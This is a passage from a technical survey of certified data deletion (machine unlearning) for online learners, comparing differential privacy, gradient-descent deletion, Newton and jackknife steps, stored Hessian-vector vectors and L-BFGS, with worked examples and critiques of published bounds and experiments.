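The factor ζ becomes large when the window contains little data in some direction. The regret is linear in T because the estimate never uses more than s items, however long the stream is. If ζ stays the same, quadrupling the window length halves the bound. Li and colleagues mistakenly define regret as a sum of squared errors, but their algorithm and proof add up absolute errors. The factor √(d/s) fits absolute errors, since squared errors would normally scale with d/s.

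Li and colleagues trace the linear growth to a term that is zero only if the departing item has zero leverage, which can't happen in every round. When the window covers all d directions, the leverages of its s items add up to d, so a typical departing item has leverage d/s.

Without a penalty, removing an item can also leave a direction with no data, and the inverse then no longer exists. Li and colleagues call this rank swinging, because the rank of the matrix rises and falls as items are added and removed. In their example, there are 100 features, and each item has one nonzero feature chosen at random. On average, a window of 100 such items misses about 37 of the features, and even a window of 500 misses at least one nearly half the time.

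Their remedy is ridge regression with a penalty that grows with √s and with the noise level estimated from the window. They simulated it with 100 features, 3,000 rounds and windows of 20 to 80 items. The adaptive penalty was the best or nearly the best they tried, and regret grew linearly in all of these settings. When two to four items arrived for each one deleted, the data accumulated and regret grew slower than linearly.

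### Protecting every item in advance

A differentially private learner limits from the start how much its outputs reveal about any single item. It does nothing in response to a deletion request, because its outputs already have almost the same distribution as they would without the item.

Follow-the-regularized-leader suits this purpose because it uses the data only through a running sum of gradients. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* keeps that sum private with tree aggregation, a standard technique. The learner groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise to the gradient sum of each block. The running sum after round 6 is the noisy sum for rounds 1 to 4 plus the noisy sum for rounds 5 and 6. In a million rounds, each gradient enters at most 20 blocks and each running sum combines at most 20. The noise in the running sum therefore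 grows with a power of log T, far more slowly than if the learner added fresh noise to every gradient.

Differential privacy compares streams that differ in one item, while k deletions change k items. Hu and colleagues account for this with a rule from Mironov, under which each doubling of the number of differing items halves the order of the Rényi bound and triples its value. Reaching k items takes log₂ k doublings, so a private learner with a Rényi bound of ρ at order α, where α is at least 2k, meets their deletion definition for any k deletions with a bound of about k^1.6 ρ at order α/k.

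Suppose the target is still a bound of 0.25 at order 47.5, but for eight deletions. The learner must then be private with a bound of 0.25/27, or about 0.009, at order 380. If one item can shift the hidden quantity by at most r, this requires Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 143r, compared with 9.7r for a single deletion. Eight items together shift the quantity by at most 8r, so a direct calculation shows that σ ≈ 78r is enough. Either way, the learner has to fix k before the stream starts, because it sets the noise level then and that level depends on k.

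How much regret does this cost? For strongly convex losses, *Differentially Private Online Submodular Optimization* (2018) restates a bound by Smith and Thakurta of order

d(L + μD)² log^2.5 T/(εμ)

Covering k deletions means replacing ε with ε/k, which gives the bound dk log^2.5 T/ε in Hu and colleagues' comparison. With a thousand parameters (d), ten deletions, a million rounds (T) and ε = 0.5, this expression is about 14 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

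For convex losses, Hu and colleagues give dk√T/ε in their text and k√(dT log^2.5 T) in their table. Both overstate the price. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Private Online Optimization in the Realizable Regime* (2023) gives a bound for the tree-based learner that, over T rounds and leaving out logarithms, amounts to

LD√T + d^¼ √(T/ε)

With a thousand parameters, d^¼ is only 5.6, and replacing ε with ε/k multiplies the second term by √k. Ignoring constants, restarting still has the smaller bound for both kinds of loss. On these bounds, someone who wants only deletion therefore has no reason to prefer a private learner to restarting after every request.

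Differential privacy compares better when the losses are linear. *The Price of Differential Privacy For Online Learning* (2017) modifies the tree so that the noise in every running sum has the same distribution. In expectation, the learner then does as well as one that draws its noise once at the start, so privacy adds a separate term to the regret without changing the main term.

An adaptive adversary, who reacts to the learner's outputs, makes the problem harder. In prediction with experts, the learner follows one of N advisers in each round and then sees how all of them did. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that over T rounds, no private learner has sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary if ε is at or below 1/√T. The conversion divides ε by the number of deletions k, so it reaches this limit at about k = ε√T. With ε = 0.5 and a million rounds,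 that is 500 deletions.

*Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (2026) shows that if the adversary fixes the losses in advance, a private learner can achieve regret of order √L*, up to logarithmic factors, where L* is the total loss of the best expert. Against an adaptive adversary, a private learner cannot avoid regret of order √T. This lower bound may not apply to a learner that only has to honour deletion requests.

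*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) explains why deletion can need less noise than differential privacy. A deletion certificate compares two runs with the same retained items, so both runs can set their noise based on those items. Differential privacy compares arbitrary datasets that differ in one item, and a noise level that depends on the data can itself reveal that item. Consider ridge regression with one feature, λ = 1, and all features and targets between −1 and 1. If every other item has feature 0, a single item can move the slope from 0 to 0.5, and a private learner must add enough noise to cover that case. If the squared features of the retained items add up to 999 and their slope is at most 1, a single item moves the slope by at most about 0.002. A deletion method that uses this sum to set its noise needs about 250 times less.

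A private learner has higher regret, but its guarantee also covers the models it published before the request, which none of the other procedures can do. Its outputs also don't reveal whether anyone asked for deletion, because they don't depend on the requests. However, if the learner stores exact block sums alongside the noisy ones, the exact sums still include the deleted item's gradient.

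## Moving the model towards the retrained solution with gradient steps

Before adding noise, a learner that has kept its past items can shrink the residual by taking gradient steps on the items that remain. This idea comes from the offline setting, where the learner trains on a fixed dataset.

### Descent-to-delete on a fixed dataset

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) starts with a model that nearly minimizes the average loss over n items. After a deletion, the learner takes I gradient steps from its current model on the average loss over the retained items. Each step uses all the retained items. The learner then publishes the result with Gaussian noise added.

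A few steps are enough because the model starts close to its target. If every loss is μ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, removing one item moves the minimizer by at most 2L/(μn). If the losses are also β-smooth, a step of size 2/(β + μ) multiplies the distance to the minimizer by at most the contraction factor

γ = (β − μ)/(β + μ)

Errors left over from earlier deletions do not pile up, because each new descent shrinks them too. As long as the dataset keeps at least half its original size, the distance between the learner's model and a retrained one stays below

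r = (8L/(μn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I)

after any number of deletions. Neel and colleagues state that the guarantee also holds for requests that react to published models.

In the one-feature regression from earlier, L = 2, μ = 0.5 and β = 2, so γ = 0.6. With a million items, ten steps reduce r to about 0.0000002. Retraining from an arbitrary starting point takes 33 steps under the same theorem, because the starting point may be a distance of 1 from the minimizer instead of 0.000008. The difference of 23 steps grows only with the logarithm of n.

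These figures assume that the learner keeps a secret copy of the model without noise. If it carries forward the noisy model instead, as an OGD learner does, each descent also has to undo the noise from the previous deletion. With a thousand parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem then requires about 21 steps instead of ten. For losses that are only convex, the method adds a penalty to create curvature, but Neel and colleagues could not make that version work without the secret copy.

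### Adapting the method to OGD

An OGD model may be far from the minimizer of its past losses. When the items are independent draws, the distance is typically of order L/(μ√τ), hundreds of times the 2L/(μτ) by which one deletion moves the minimizer after a million rounds. Hu and colleagues therefore add a phase to the descent. When a deletion arrives in round τ, their active method does the following:

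1. It takes the ordinary OGD step.
2. It takes I₁ gradient steps on the average of all past losses, including the deleted one.
3. It takes I₂ gradient steps on the average of the retained losses.
4. It adds Gaussian noise.

The theorem requires

I₁ ≥ ln(μDτ/L)/ln(1/γ) and I₂ ≥ 2.2 ln k/ln(1/γ)

The first phase brings the model within L/(μτ) of the minimizer of all past losses, wherever the model started. The second phase moves it towards the minimizer without the deleted items. I₂ grows with k because each successive deletion gets a smaller share of the total divergence ρ, and the bound on the gap between the two minimizers grows with the number of deleted items. With the same constants as before, a million rounds and ten deletions, the first phase takes 25 steps and the second takes 10.

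(The printed algorithm uses steps of 1/(β + μ), half as long as the stated γ needs. Those steps shrink distances by a factor of only 0.8, and the total rises from 35 to 79. Doubling the step size fixes this.)

In the guessing game, β and μ are equal, so γ is zero and one step reaches the minimizer. After round 5 the learner is at 0.60, the mean of all five numbers, and the first phase leaves it there. One step on the four retained numbers then moves it to 0.55. The reference run, which skipped the 0.8, starts at 0.48, but it also takes descent steps in this round and moves to 0.55, so the residual is zero.

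This also means that the certificate doesn't need the first phase. The reference run takes all its I₁ + I₂ steps on the retained items. If the learner did the same, every step would shrink the residual by a factor of γ, however far both models were from the minimizer. Because the learner's first phase includes the deleted items, the two runs can differ by up to 2(i + 1)L/(μτ) at the i-th deletion, and the second phase has to reduce that difference. Ordinary OGD with step sizes 1/(μt) has a smaller bound. An item moves the model by at most L/(μu) when it arrives, and after the first few rounds, each later round t multiplies that gap by at most 1 − 1/t, which leaves a residual of at most L/(μτ) in round τ. For the first deletion, the first phase therefore makes the bound four times larger before the second phase reduces it.

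The first phase also conflicts with erasure, because at the second deletion it runs over every past loss, including the one deleted earlier. The learner would have to keep an item whose owner had already withdrawn it. Taking all the steps on retained items avoids this too.

The certificate also requires that each deleted item arrived no earlier than the previous deletion. The seven-number example violates this condition because the learner deletes the 0.8 after round 5 and then the 0.9, which arrived in round 4. In a service with many users, after one person's deletion the theorem would no longer cover deleting data that everyone else had already supplied.

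### The regret theorem and its assumption

Write gᵢ for the number of rounds between deletions i − 1 and i. For a Rényi bound of ρ at order α, Hu and colleagues state that the active method's regret is of order

log T + k(LD² + αLd/(μρ)) + Σᵢ gᵢγ^gᵢ + L²k²/μ

The bound does not depend on when the deleted items arrived. The sum adds at most 0.72 per deletion when γ = 0.6. The last term accounts for the changing comparator and is of order k, by the earlier argument about that comparator.

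The theorem assumes that all the losses between two consecutive deletions have the same minimizer, and that this minimizer lies within 1/τᵢ of the minimizer of all the losses up to round τᵢ. The regret bound depends on this assumption, but the certificate does not.

In the guessing game, the minimizer of each loss is the number itself, so all the numbers between two deletions would have to be equal. If the first 100,000 numbers are all 0.6 and a deletion follows, the next 100,000 must also equal one another and lie within about 0.00001 of 0.6.

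A one-feature regression satisfies the shared-minimizer assumption if every target is exactly 0.6 times its feature. With more features, the assumption conflicts with strong convexity, because a single item's loss is strongly convex only with a penalty on the parameters. The minimizer of the penalized loss is a multiple of the item's feature vector, so items with different feature directions generally have different minimizers. Penalized logistic regression has the same problem. Both conditions can hold if each round has a batch of noise-free items whose features span every direction, but few real streams are like this.

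The proof also wrongly treats every OGD round as shrinking distances by a factor of γ, although steps of 1/(μt) guarantee only a factor of 1 − 1/t. Between rounds 500,000 and 1,000,000, for example, distances are guaranteed only to halve, while the proof assumes they shrink by a factor of 0.6^500,000. The order of the bound is still correct, because the assumption already implies that the minimizers of successive intervals lie within order 1/τ of each other.

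For a stream in random order, a short calculation gives a similar result without a shared minimizer. The descent leaves the model near the minimizer of the items so far, whose expected squared distance from the minimizer of the whole stream is at most L²/(μ²τ). In the standard OGD analysis, continuing from a new model adds at most μτ/2 times this squared distance, so each deletion adds about L²/(2μ), or 4 in the running example. Over a million rounds, ten deletions raise the bound from 59 to about 99, excluding the noise and the changing comparator, while restarting raises it to 546. Active deletion therefore looks useful on ordinary randomly ordered data, although the published theorem gives no regret bound for this case.

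### The cost in single-item gradients

Hu and colleagues' comparison of methods lists the computation per deletion as about log τ for the active method and τ for retraining, but the two figures are in different units. Retraining replays the stream with OGD, and each of its τ steps needs the gradient of one item. Each step of the active method needs the gradients of all the past items, since the algorithm descends "on all points till now". Neel and colleagues count these gradients explicitly, as about nI gradient computations for I steps on n items.

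The active method therefore needs about τ log τ single-item gradients per deletion, multiplied by a factor that grows with the condition number. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives the same kind of count for minimizing an average loss, which is nd(β/μ) times the logarithm of the ratio of starting error to target error. The extra factor of d converts the count from gradients to arithmetic operations.

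The table compares the costs of a deletion after a million rounds, when the learner plans for ten deletions. The last row lowers μ to 0.002 and leaves β, L and D unchanged.

| Procedure | Steps in sequence | Single-item gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the stream | up to 1 million | up to 1 million |
| Active method, condition number 4 | 35 | 35 million |
| Active method, condition number 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 6 billion |

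The active method therefore increases computation instead of reducing it as claimed. Even one descent step requires about as many gradients as replaying the entire stream, and replaying is exact. Replaying from a saved model takes only τ − u gradients. Hu and colleagues write that their algorithms add only constant-factor computational overhead. This is true of their passive method, which only adds noise, but not of the active one.

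The active method saves no memory compared with replaying, because both need every past loss. Squared error is an exception, because the learner can compute the gradient of the total loss from the two sums used in ridge regression, without storing the items. But those sums also allow exact removal, so there is no reason to take gradient steps.

### When gradient steps are still worth using

The active method has one advantage over replaying, which is that it needs fewer sequential steps. An OGD replay must compute its gradients in order, because each depends on the model that the previous step produced. In a descent step, the learner computes all the gradients at the same model, so it can divide them among many processors. With a thousand processors and negligible communication time, the 35 steps in the table take about as long as 35,000 sequential gradients, while a full replay still takes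 a million. The log τ entry is a fair measure of waiting time when there are enough processors, but not of total work or energy.

Descent can also help when the learner cannot replay the items because it kept them but not their order. It is the natural choice when the goal is the minimizer of the retained losses rather than the model OGD would have reached. In either case, the learner should take all its steps on the retained items and calculate the noise for that version of descent. If the deleted item arrived before an earlier deletion, the calculation must also include the item's influence on the descent performed for that deletion.

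For strongly convex losses late in a long stream, though, the descent may not be needed. After a million rounds in the one-feature regression, the residual is at most 0.000004 even without any descent. Hiding one such residual at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 takes noise with σ of about 0.00003, which moves a model with a thousand parameters by less than 0.001. Computing 35 million gradients to reduce the residual further would be hard to justify. The descent helps more early in the stream or when μ is small, but a small μ also brings γ close to 1, which slows the descent.

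Smaller batches could reduce the work. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a deletion guarantee for convex losses when the learner adds noise to its gradient steps. In the paper's experiments, the method performed about as well as the best earlier gradient-based methods under the same privacy constraint, while using 2% as many gradient computations with mini-batches and 10% as many with full batches. A reduction to 2% would cut the 35 passes in the table to less than one, making descent competitive with a full replay. However, the guarantee covers a learner that adds noise throughout training on a fixed dataset, so it does not apply directly to an OGD learner that adds noise only when it deletes.

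## Deletion with second derivatives: Newton steps, stored vectors and step-size conditions

Gradient descent needs many steps because each step uses only the slope of the loss. A learner that also uses the curvature can move to an estimate of the retrained model in a single step.

### The Newton deletion step

Suppose a model w* minimizes the total loss over n items, and the owners of k items ask for deletion. Let G be the total loss of the n − k retained items, and g the sum of the deleted items' gradients at w*. The gradient of the full total is zero at w*, so the gradient of G there is −g. Near w*, a quadratic function approximates G:

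G(w* + v) ≈ G(w*) − gᵀv + ½vᵀHv

H is the Hessian of G at w*. The right-hand side is smallest where −g + Hv = 0, so the Newton deletion step moves the model to

w* + H⁻¹g

In the guessing game, the minimizer after five rounds is 0.6. The gradient of the loss on 0.8 is 2(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.4, and the four retained losses have a total curvature of 8. The Newton step is therefore −0.4/8 = −0.05, which gives 0.55, the mean of the other four numbers. The step is exact for every quadratic loss, and for ridge regression it is the rank-one formula used for exact removal.

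For other losses, the step misses because the Hessian changes along the way. Suppose each loss's Hessian changes by at most C per unit of distance. A step of length s then leaves an average gradient of at most Cs²/2 on the retained items, and strong convexity converts this into a distance of at most Cs²/(2μ). The step is no longer than kL/(μ(n − k)), so

r ≤ (C/2μ) · (kL/(μ(n − k)))²

This residual is of order k²/n², whereas ignoring the request leaves one of order k/n. With a million items, L = 2, μ = 0.5 and C = 1, one deletion leaves a residual of at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ if the learner does nothing, and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after a Newton step.

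### Storage and deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues store only w* and the Hessian of the total loss at w*. When a deletion request supplies the item again, the learner computes the item's gradient and Hessian at w*, subtracts that Hessian from the stored one, solves for the Newton step and adds Gaussian noise. The stored Hessian takes as much memory as the inverse matrix in ridge regression, regardless of the number of items.

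Sekhari and colleagues measure the damage by deletion capacity, the largest k for which the expected loss on new items stays within 0.01 of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses which k of the n independently drawn items to delete. The noise moves the model by about σ√d, and σ is proportional to the residual. For the Newton step this movement is of order (k²/n²)√d, so it stays below a fixed limit as long as k is at most of order n/d^¼. A differentially private learner does not use the identity of the deleted items, so its noise must mask a shift of order k/n, and its capacity is of order n/√d. With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the capacity is a tenth of the data for the Newton step and a hundredth for the private learner. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap that Sekhari and colleagues had left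 between the upper and lower bounds for private learners.

No method can have a capacity close to n for every problem. Suppose the items are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, the loss is squared error, and all k deleted items are 1s. The mean of the retained items is then about k/(2(n − k)) too low. The square of this error reaches 0.01 at k = n/6, so even exact retraining can't keep it within 0.01 after more deletions than that.

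### Reusing one inverse Hessian

The Newton step requires solving a new system of equations for each request, which takes about d³ operations, or a billion for a model with a thousand parameters. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, replace H with the Hessian of all n items. The learner inverts this matrix once, and each deletion then takes about d² operations. Statisticians call this approximation the infinitesimal jackknife.

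In the guessing game, the curvature of all five losses is 10, so the step is −0.04 and the model ends at 0.56 instead of 0.55. In ridge regression, the approximation omits the division by 1 − h, where h is the leverage of the deleted item. The earlier two-feature example had h = 0.5, so the jackknife would make only half the necessary correction. Suriyakumar and Wilson bound the residual by

2k²βL/(μ²n²) + k²CL²/(μ³n²)

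The first term comes from using the old Hessian. The order is still k²/n², so the deletion capacity has the same order as for the Newton step. The method also handles penalties that have no derivative at zero, such as the sum of the parameters' absolute values.

The jackknife evaluates each deleted item's gradient at the original minimizer, so the learner must keep that minimizer or store every item's gradient at it, which takes nd numbers. Either way, the stored state still depends on deleted items, so the certificate covers only what the learner publishes.

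The printed noise rule for smooth penalties also adds too little noise. Each correction starts from the previous noisy model and adds independent noise with standard deviation proportional to 1, 3, 5 and so on. After k deletions, these standard deviations sum to k², which matches the residual bound, but independent noise combines by adding variances. After ten deletions, the combined standard deviation is therefore about 36 times the first one instead of 100 times. The version for non-smooth penalties avoids this by keeping a noise-free model and adding the full noise to each published copy.

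Suriyakumar and Wilson tested the jackknife on logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. Across 5,000 successive deletions, about 40% of the data, the jackknife ran 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the Newton step, with little loss of accuracy. However, the experiment does not demonstrate certified deletion, because they fixed the noise scale at 0.01, while the theorem's bound on the residual is on the order of 100,000βL with their penalty of 0.001 and 40% of the data deleted.

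They also show that both methods fail when the learner has tuned a setting on the data. In their example, n − 1 items equal −1/n and one equals n. Cross-validation chooses an infinite penalty because of the outlier, so the model is 0. Without the outlier, it chooses no penalty, and the retrained model is −1/n. The deletion step leaves the model at 0, and noise of order 1/n² cannot hide the difference of 1/n from the retrained model. An online learner that tunes its step size on the stream could have the same problem.

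### Why a running learner breaks the formula

Both methods assume that the model is at the minimizer, but an OGD model usually isn't. Away from the minimizer, the gradient of G also includes the gradient of the full total loss, which the learner can't compute from the deleted items alone.

Suppose the learner plays the guessing game with a fixed step of 0.25, starting from 0.5. Each update moves it halfway to the new number, and after five rounds it is at 0.659. If the owner of the third number, 0.5, requests deletion, the reference run ends at 0.669 and the mean of the retained numbers is 0.625. The Newton formula gives a step of 2(0.659 − 0.5)/8 = 0.040, which moves the model to 0.699, further from both targets than before. The residual from the reference run has tripled, from 0.009 to 0.030, because the formula gives every item equal weight, while later updates had already removed most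 of the third number's influence.

### Following the gap through the updates

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* avoids the assumption by estimating how the deletion would have changed the training run. Take a stream with one item per update, and let vₜ be the reference run's model minus the learner's. In round u the learner takes a step and the reference run stays where it is, so the gap becomes ηᵤ∇fᵤ(wᵤ). In every later round, both runs take a step on the same item. The difference between their gradients is about Hₜvₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of fₜ at the learner's model, so

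vₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ)vₜ

Here I is the identity matrix. Applying this up to round τ gives an estimate of the whole gap:

aᵤ = (I − η_τH_τ) ⋯ (I − ηᵤ₊₁Hᵤ₊₁) ηᵤ∇fᵤ(wᵤ)

To delete item u, the learner adds aᵤ to its model and then adds noise. (The paper trains in batches over several passes through the data, so its vector is a sum with one term per pass.)

In the running example, with steps 1/(2t), the data point 0.8 arrives when the model is 0.2. The initial gap is 0.25 × 2(0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3. The next three rounds multiply it by 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which leaves −0.12. Adding this to the final model, 0.6, gives 0.48, which exactly matches the reference run's result.

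The learner needs only the product Hv, so it never has to form the Hessian H. For squared error, this product is 2x(xᵀv), which takes two passes over the feature vector x. For other losses, standard software computes it by differentiating the inner product of the gradient and v, which takes about as much computation as another gradient. The learner starts a vector for each new item and updates all its existing vectors in every round, so they are ready when a deletion request arrives.

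To delete several items, the learner adds their vectors. The paper proves that this gives the same result as estimating the joint deletion directly, but both are approximations. Suppose the owners of 0.8 and 0.9 both request deletion after round 5. The two vectors are −0.12 and −0.08, so the learner moves from 0.60 to 0.40, while the reference run that skips both is at 0.36. Each vector is exact for its own deletion, but their sum is off by 0.04 because the first includes the shrinking caused by the update on 0.9, which the reference run never makes. The paper's proof bounds the error for a single item and its theorem multiplies this by k, so the bound does not account for such interactions. More generally, *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) notes that keeping the error of this additive approximation small in practice usually requires significant changes to the learning algorithm.

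### What the stored vectors cost

The table gives the costs reported in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, ignoring constants. The deletion column is for one request covering k items.

| Method | Preparation | Numbers stored | Work per deletion request | Stated residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | nd² | d² | d³ + kd² | k²/n² |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | d³ + nd² | d² | d² + kd | k²/n² |
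| Stored vectors | n²d | nd | kd | kρⁿ |

The contraction factor ρ is assumed to be below 1. The preparation entry n²d is based on the assumptions that the number of passes is small compared with the batch size and that a Hessian-vector product takes the same computation for a batch as for a single item. If each item's product is counted separately, the work is n²d times the number of passes.

Stored vectors use less memory than a Hessian only when there are fewer items than parameters, and a long stream has more. With a million items and a thousand parameters, the Hessian takes 2 megabytes and the vectors take 4 gigabytes, as much as the stream itself. A learner with that much memory could keep the data and replay them exactly. Storing vectors allows a faster response to each request than replaying the data, but requires much more computation beforehand. The learner has to update about t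 vectors in round t, which adds up to about 500 billion Hessian-vector products over a million rounds.

The vectors are also derived from personal data. The paper suggests that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request. This would not work as it stands in a stream, because each vector changes every round. Deleting one person's vector also leaves that person's influence in the other vectors, since the learner computed them during a run that included their data.

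### The experiments

The main test used 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and deleted 200 of them one at a time. The logistic regression had 7,850 parameters and the small convolutional network had 21,840, so both had far more parameters than there were images. The last column gives the drop in test accuracy compared with retraining, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Time for all deletions | Preparation | Storage | Accuracy lost |
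|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Newton step | 509 s | 2,550 s | 0.23 GB | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression | Jackknife | 23 s | 2,550 s | 0.23 GB | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression | Stored vectors | 0.0073 s | 220 s | 0.03 GB | 0.25 |
| Convolutional network | Newton step | 5,810 s | 29,100 s | 1.78 GB | 10.25 |
| Convolutional network | Jackknife | 191 s | 29,100 s | 1.78 GB | 11.00 |
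| Convolutional network | Stored vectors | 0.0268 s | 534 s | 0.08 GB | 2.25 |

The paper reports that deletion with stored vectors was 93,376 times faster than retraining for logistic regression and 25,821 times faster for the network. These ratios exclude preparation time and imply that 200 full retrainings took about 680 seconds for logistic regression and 690 seconds for the network. With preparation included, stored vectors were about 3 times faster for logistic regression and 1.3 times faster for the network. Retraining would have been faster overall for fewer than about 65 deletions with logistic regression and 155 with the network.

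The privacy settings weaken the results further. The network's guarantee used ε = 100, which gives almost no protection because it lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 10⁴³. Logistic regression used ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, and its measured residual was 0.15. Under the classical rule, hiding that residual requires Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.57 on each parameter, enough to move the whole parameter vector a distance of about 50. It's hard to see how accuracy could fall by only 0.25 points under that much noise.

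The measured residuals are better evidence for the method because they don't depend on the noise. With 30% of the images deleted, the residual for logistic regression was 0.210 with stored vectors and 0.247 with either of the other methods. An attacker who compared the models before and after deletion did about as well against stored vectors as against full retraining, with an AUC of 0.91 versus 0.89 at a deletion rate of 1%.

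A larger test used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on 50,000 images. The learner deleted 50 images with a residual of 0.06, and adding the vector took 0.6 milliseconds. But preparation took 185 seconds per image and used 0.043 gigabytes of storage for each. At that rate, preparing for a request from any of the 50,000 owners would take 107 days of computation on the same machine and require about 2,150 gigabytes.

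### Geometric steps and regret

"Online" in the paper's title means that deletion requests arrive one after another. The learner trains on a fixed dataset, and the theory bounds its loss on new items from the same distribution. The paper mentions online learning as a motivation but gives no regret bound.

The residual theorem assumes that step sizes shrink geometrically, with ηₜ₊₁ = qηₜ and q < 1. They sum to at most η/(1 − q), where η is the first step size. Since gradient norms are at most L, the parameters can move a total distance of at most Lη/(1 − q), and almost all of that movement happens early.

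In the guessing game with a first step of 0.25 and q = 0.9, the learner can move by at most 0.00013 in total after the first 100 rounds, however long the stream continues. If the first 500,000 numbers are 0 and the next 500,000 are 1, the learner settles close to 0 and then loses almost 1 in every round of the second half. Its total loss is about 500,000, while the fixed guess 0.5 loses 250,000, so the regret is about a quarter of the number of rounds. With the ordinary steps 1/(2t), regret never exceeds 15 on a stream of this length.

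The learner can do badly even without an unfavorable order. If the numbers are fair coin flips, its final guess depends mostly on the first few dozen flips, and the expected squared distance of that guess from 0.5 stays near 0.0068. Over a million rounds this adds about 6,800 to the loss. The running mean keeps improving, and its total loss is only a few units higher than that of the best fixed guess.

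### The claimed ρⁿ residual

The factor ρ is the most that an update in any round can multiply the gap. For small steps, each update multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ηₜμ, so the last and smallest step determines ρ. As the steps shrink, ρ tends to 1.

With the same first step and q = 0.9, ρ = 0.99 is valid for only 38 rounds. If ρ is recomputed for each length, ρᵀ is 0.12 after 10 rounds, 0.87 after 50 and 0.9985 after 100. The bound therefore grows with more data instead of vanishing as intended. A learner that knows T could choose q so that the last step is η/T, but then ρᵀ is about e^(−ημ), which doesn't fall with T either. According to an appendix to the paper, the bound does become a constant as T goes to infinity, but training normally stops after a finite time. That defence doesn't apply to an endless stream.

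The same assumption produces an impossible deletion capacity, of order (1/ρ)ⁿ/√d. With ρ = 0.99, d = 1,000 parameters and n = 2,000 items, this expression is about 17 million deletions. This conflicts with the upper bound by Sekhari and colleagues, restated in the paper, which limits the capacity to less than n.

The recursion itself doesn't need geometric steps. Consider μ-strongly convex losses and the ordinary OGD steps 1/(μt), after the first few rounds and with no projection. The gap caused by one deleted item is at most about L/(μt) after round t. Each later update adds an approximation error of about CL²/(2μ³t³) and multiplies the earlier error by at most 1 − 1/t. Adding these up gives

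r ≤ CL²/(μ³uτ)

If the learner ignores the request, the bound is L/(μτ), so using the stored vector reduces it by a factor of μ²u/(CL). With L = 2, μ = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound for an item that arrived in round 1,000 is 125 times smaller. With μ = 0.01 and the same L and C, the bound does not improve for any of the first 20,000 items. The approximation is therefore hardest to certify when curvature is weak, which is also when a learner most needs help with deletion.

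Interactions between deleted items also add to the residual, by up to about βL/(μ²uτ) for each pair, where u is now the later of the two arrivals. For items from the second half of the stream, the residual of k deletions is therefore of order k²/n², as for the Newton step and the jackknife. Stored vectors can thus work with low-regret steps, but without the exponential accuracy that the paper claims.

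### When second-order information saves work

If the learner has kept the retained items, it can repeat the Newton step until the residual is as small as it likes. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, compare the number of steps this takes with the number for gradient descent. They start from an exact minimizer of the average loss plus a penalty, and study linear models such as logistic regression. For a strongly convex penalty and a target residual r, the orders are

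Gradient descent: (β/μ) ln(kπ/(nμr))

Newton: M√(kπ/(nμ)) + ln(kπ/(nμr))

Here π is the size of the gradient, at the starting model, of the deleted items' average loss plus the penalty. It measures how badly the model predicts those items; if it predicts them well, deletion moves the minimizer very little. M measures how far the loss is from quadratic, and is 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic loss. The method adds a term to the Hessian that shrinks with the gradient, so that it converges even when the minimizers before and after deletion are far apart.

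The condition number β/μ multiplies the logarithm in the step count for gradient descent but does not appear in the count for Newton's method. Second-order steps are therefore attractive when the curvature is strong in some directions and weak in others. However, the Newton theorem measures distances, and therefore μ and π, on a scale set by the retained features. An ordinary penalty on w can have a small μ on that scale, so the size of the features can still affect the Newton step count through μ.

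The same scale determines the shape of the noise. The learner adds less noise in directions where the retained items have large features, because a change there would alter more predictions. If the squares of one feature sum to 100, those of another sum to 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the noise on the first feature's parameter has a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise on the second's. The printed formula for σ is conservative. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it gives about 19.8r, twice the value from the classical rule.

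Doikov and Koloskova count passes over the retained data, but a Newton pass takes more arithmetic than a gradient pass. A gradient takes about nd operations and a full Hessian about nd², so with 1,000 parameters one Newton pass takes about as much arithmetic as 1,000 gradient passes. If the first term in the Newton count is small, Newton's method saves arithmetic only when the condition number is well above d. At a condition number of 4, as in the one-feature regression, gradient descent is already fast. With 1,000 parameters and a condition number of 1,000, the two methods need a similar amount of arithmetic, though Newton's method still takes far fewer sequential steps. L-BFGS avoids computing the full Hessian by approximating the curvature from a few stored pairs.

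## Keeping a short curvature memory with online L-BFGS

L-BFGS, short for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, estimates curvature from the learner's steps. When the model moves by v and the gradient changes by r, comparing the two shows how strongly the loss curves in the direction of v. A learner that keeps the last p of these curvature pairs can approximate Newton steps while storing 2pd numbers instead of a d × d matrix. A deleted item can leave a trace in these pairs as well as in the model.

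### How curvature pairs replace a matrix

For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, r is exactly Hv. An approximate inverse Hessian K should therefore satisfy Kr = v. The BFGS update enforces this for the newest pair:

K becomes (I − vrᵀ/(vᵀr)) K (I − rvᵀ/(vᵀr)) + vvᵀ/(vᵀr)

The learner then steps along −Kg instead of −g, where g is the gradient. L-BFGS never forms K. It applies the stored pairs directly to the gradient, starting with q = g:

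1. From the newest pair to the oldest, compute a = vᵀq/(vᵀr), save it, and subtract ar from q.
2. Multiply q by vᵀr/‖r‖², using the newest pair.
3. From the oldest pair to the newest, compute b = rᵀq/(vᵀr) and add (a − b)v to q. The final q is Kg.

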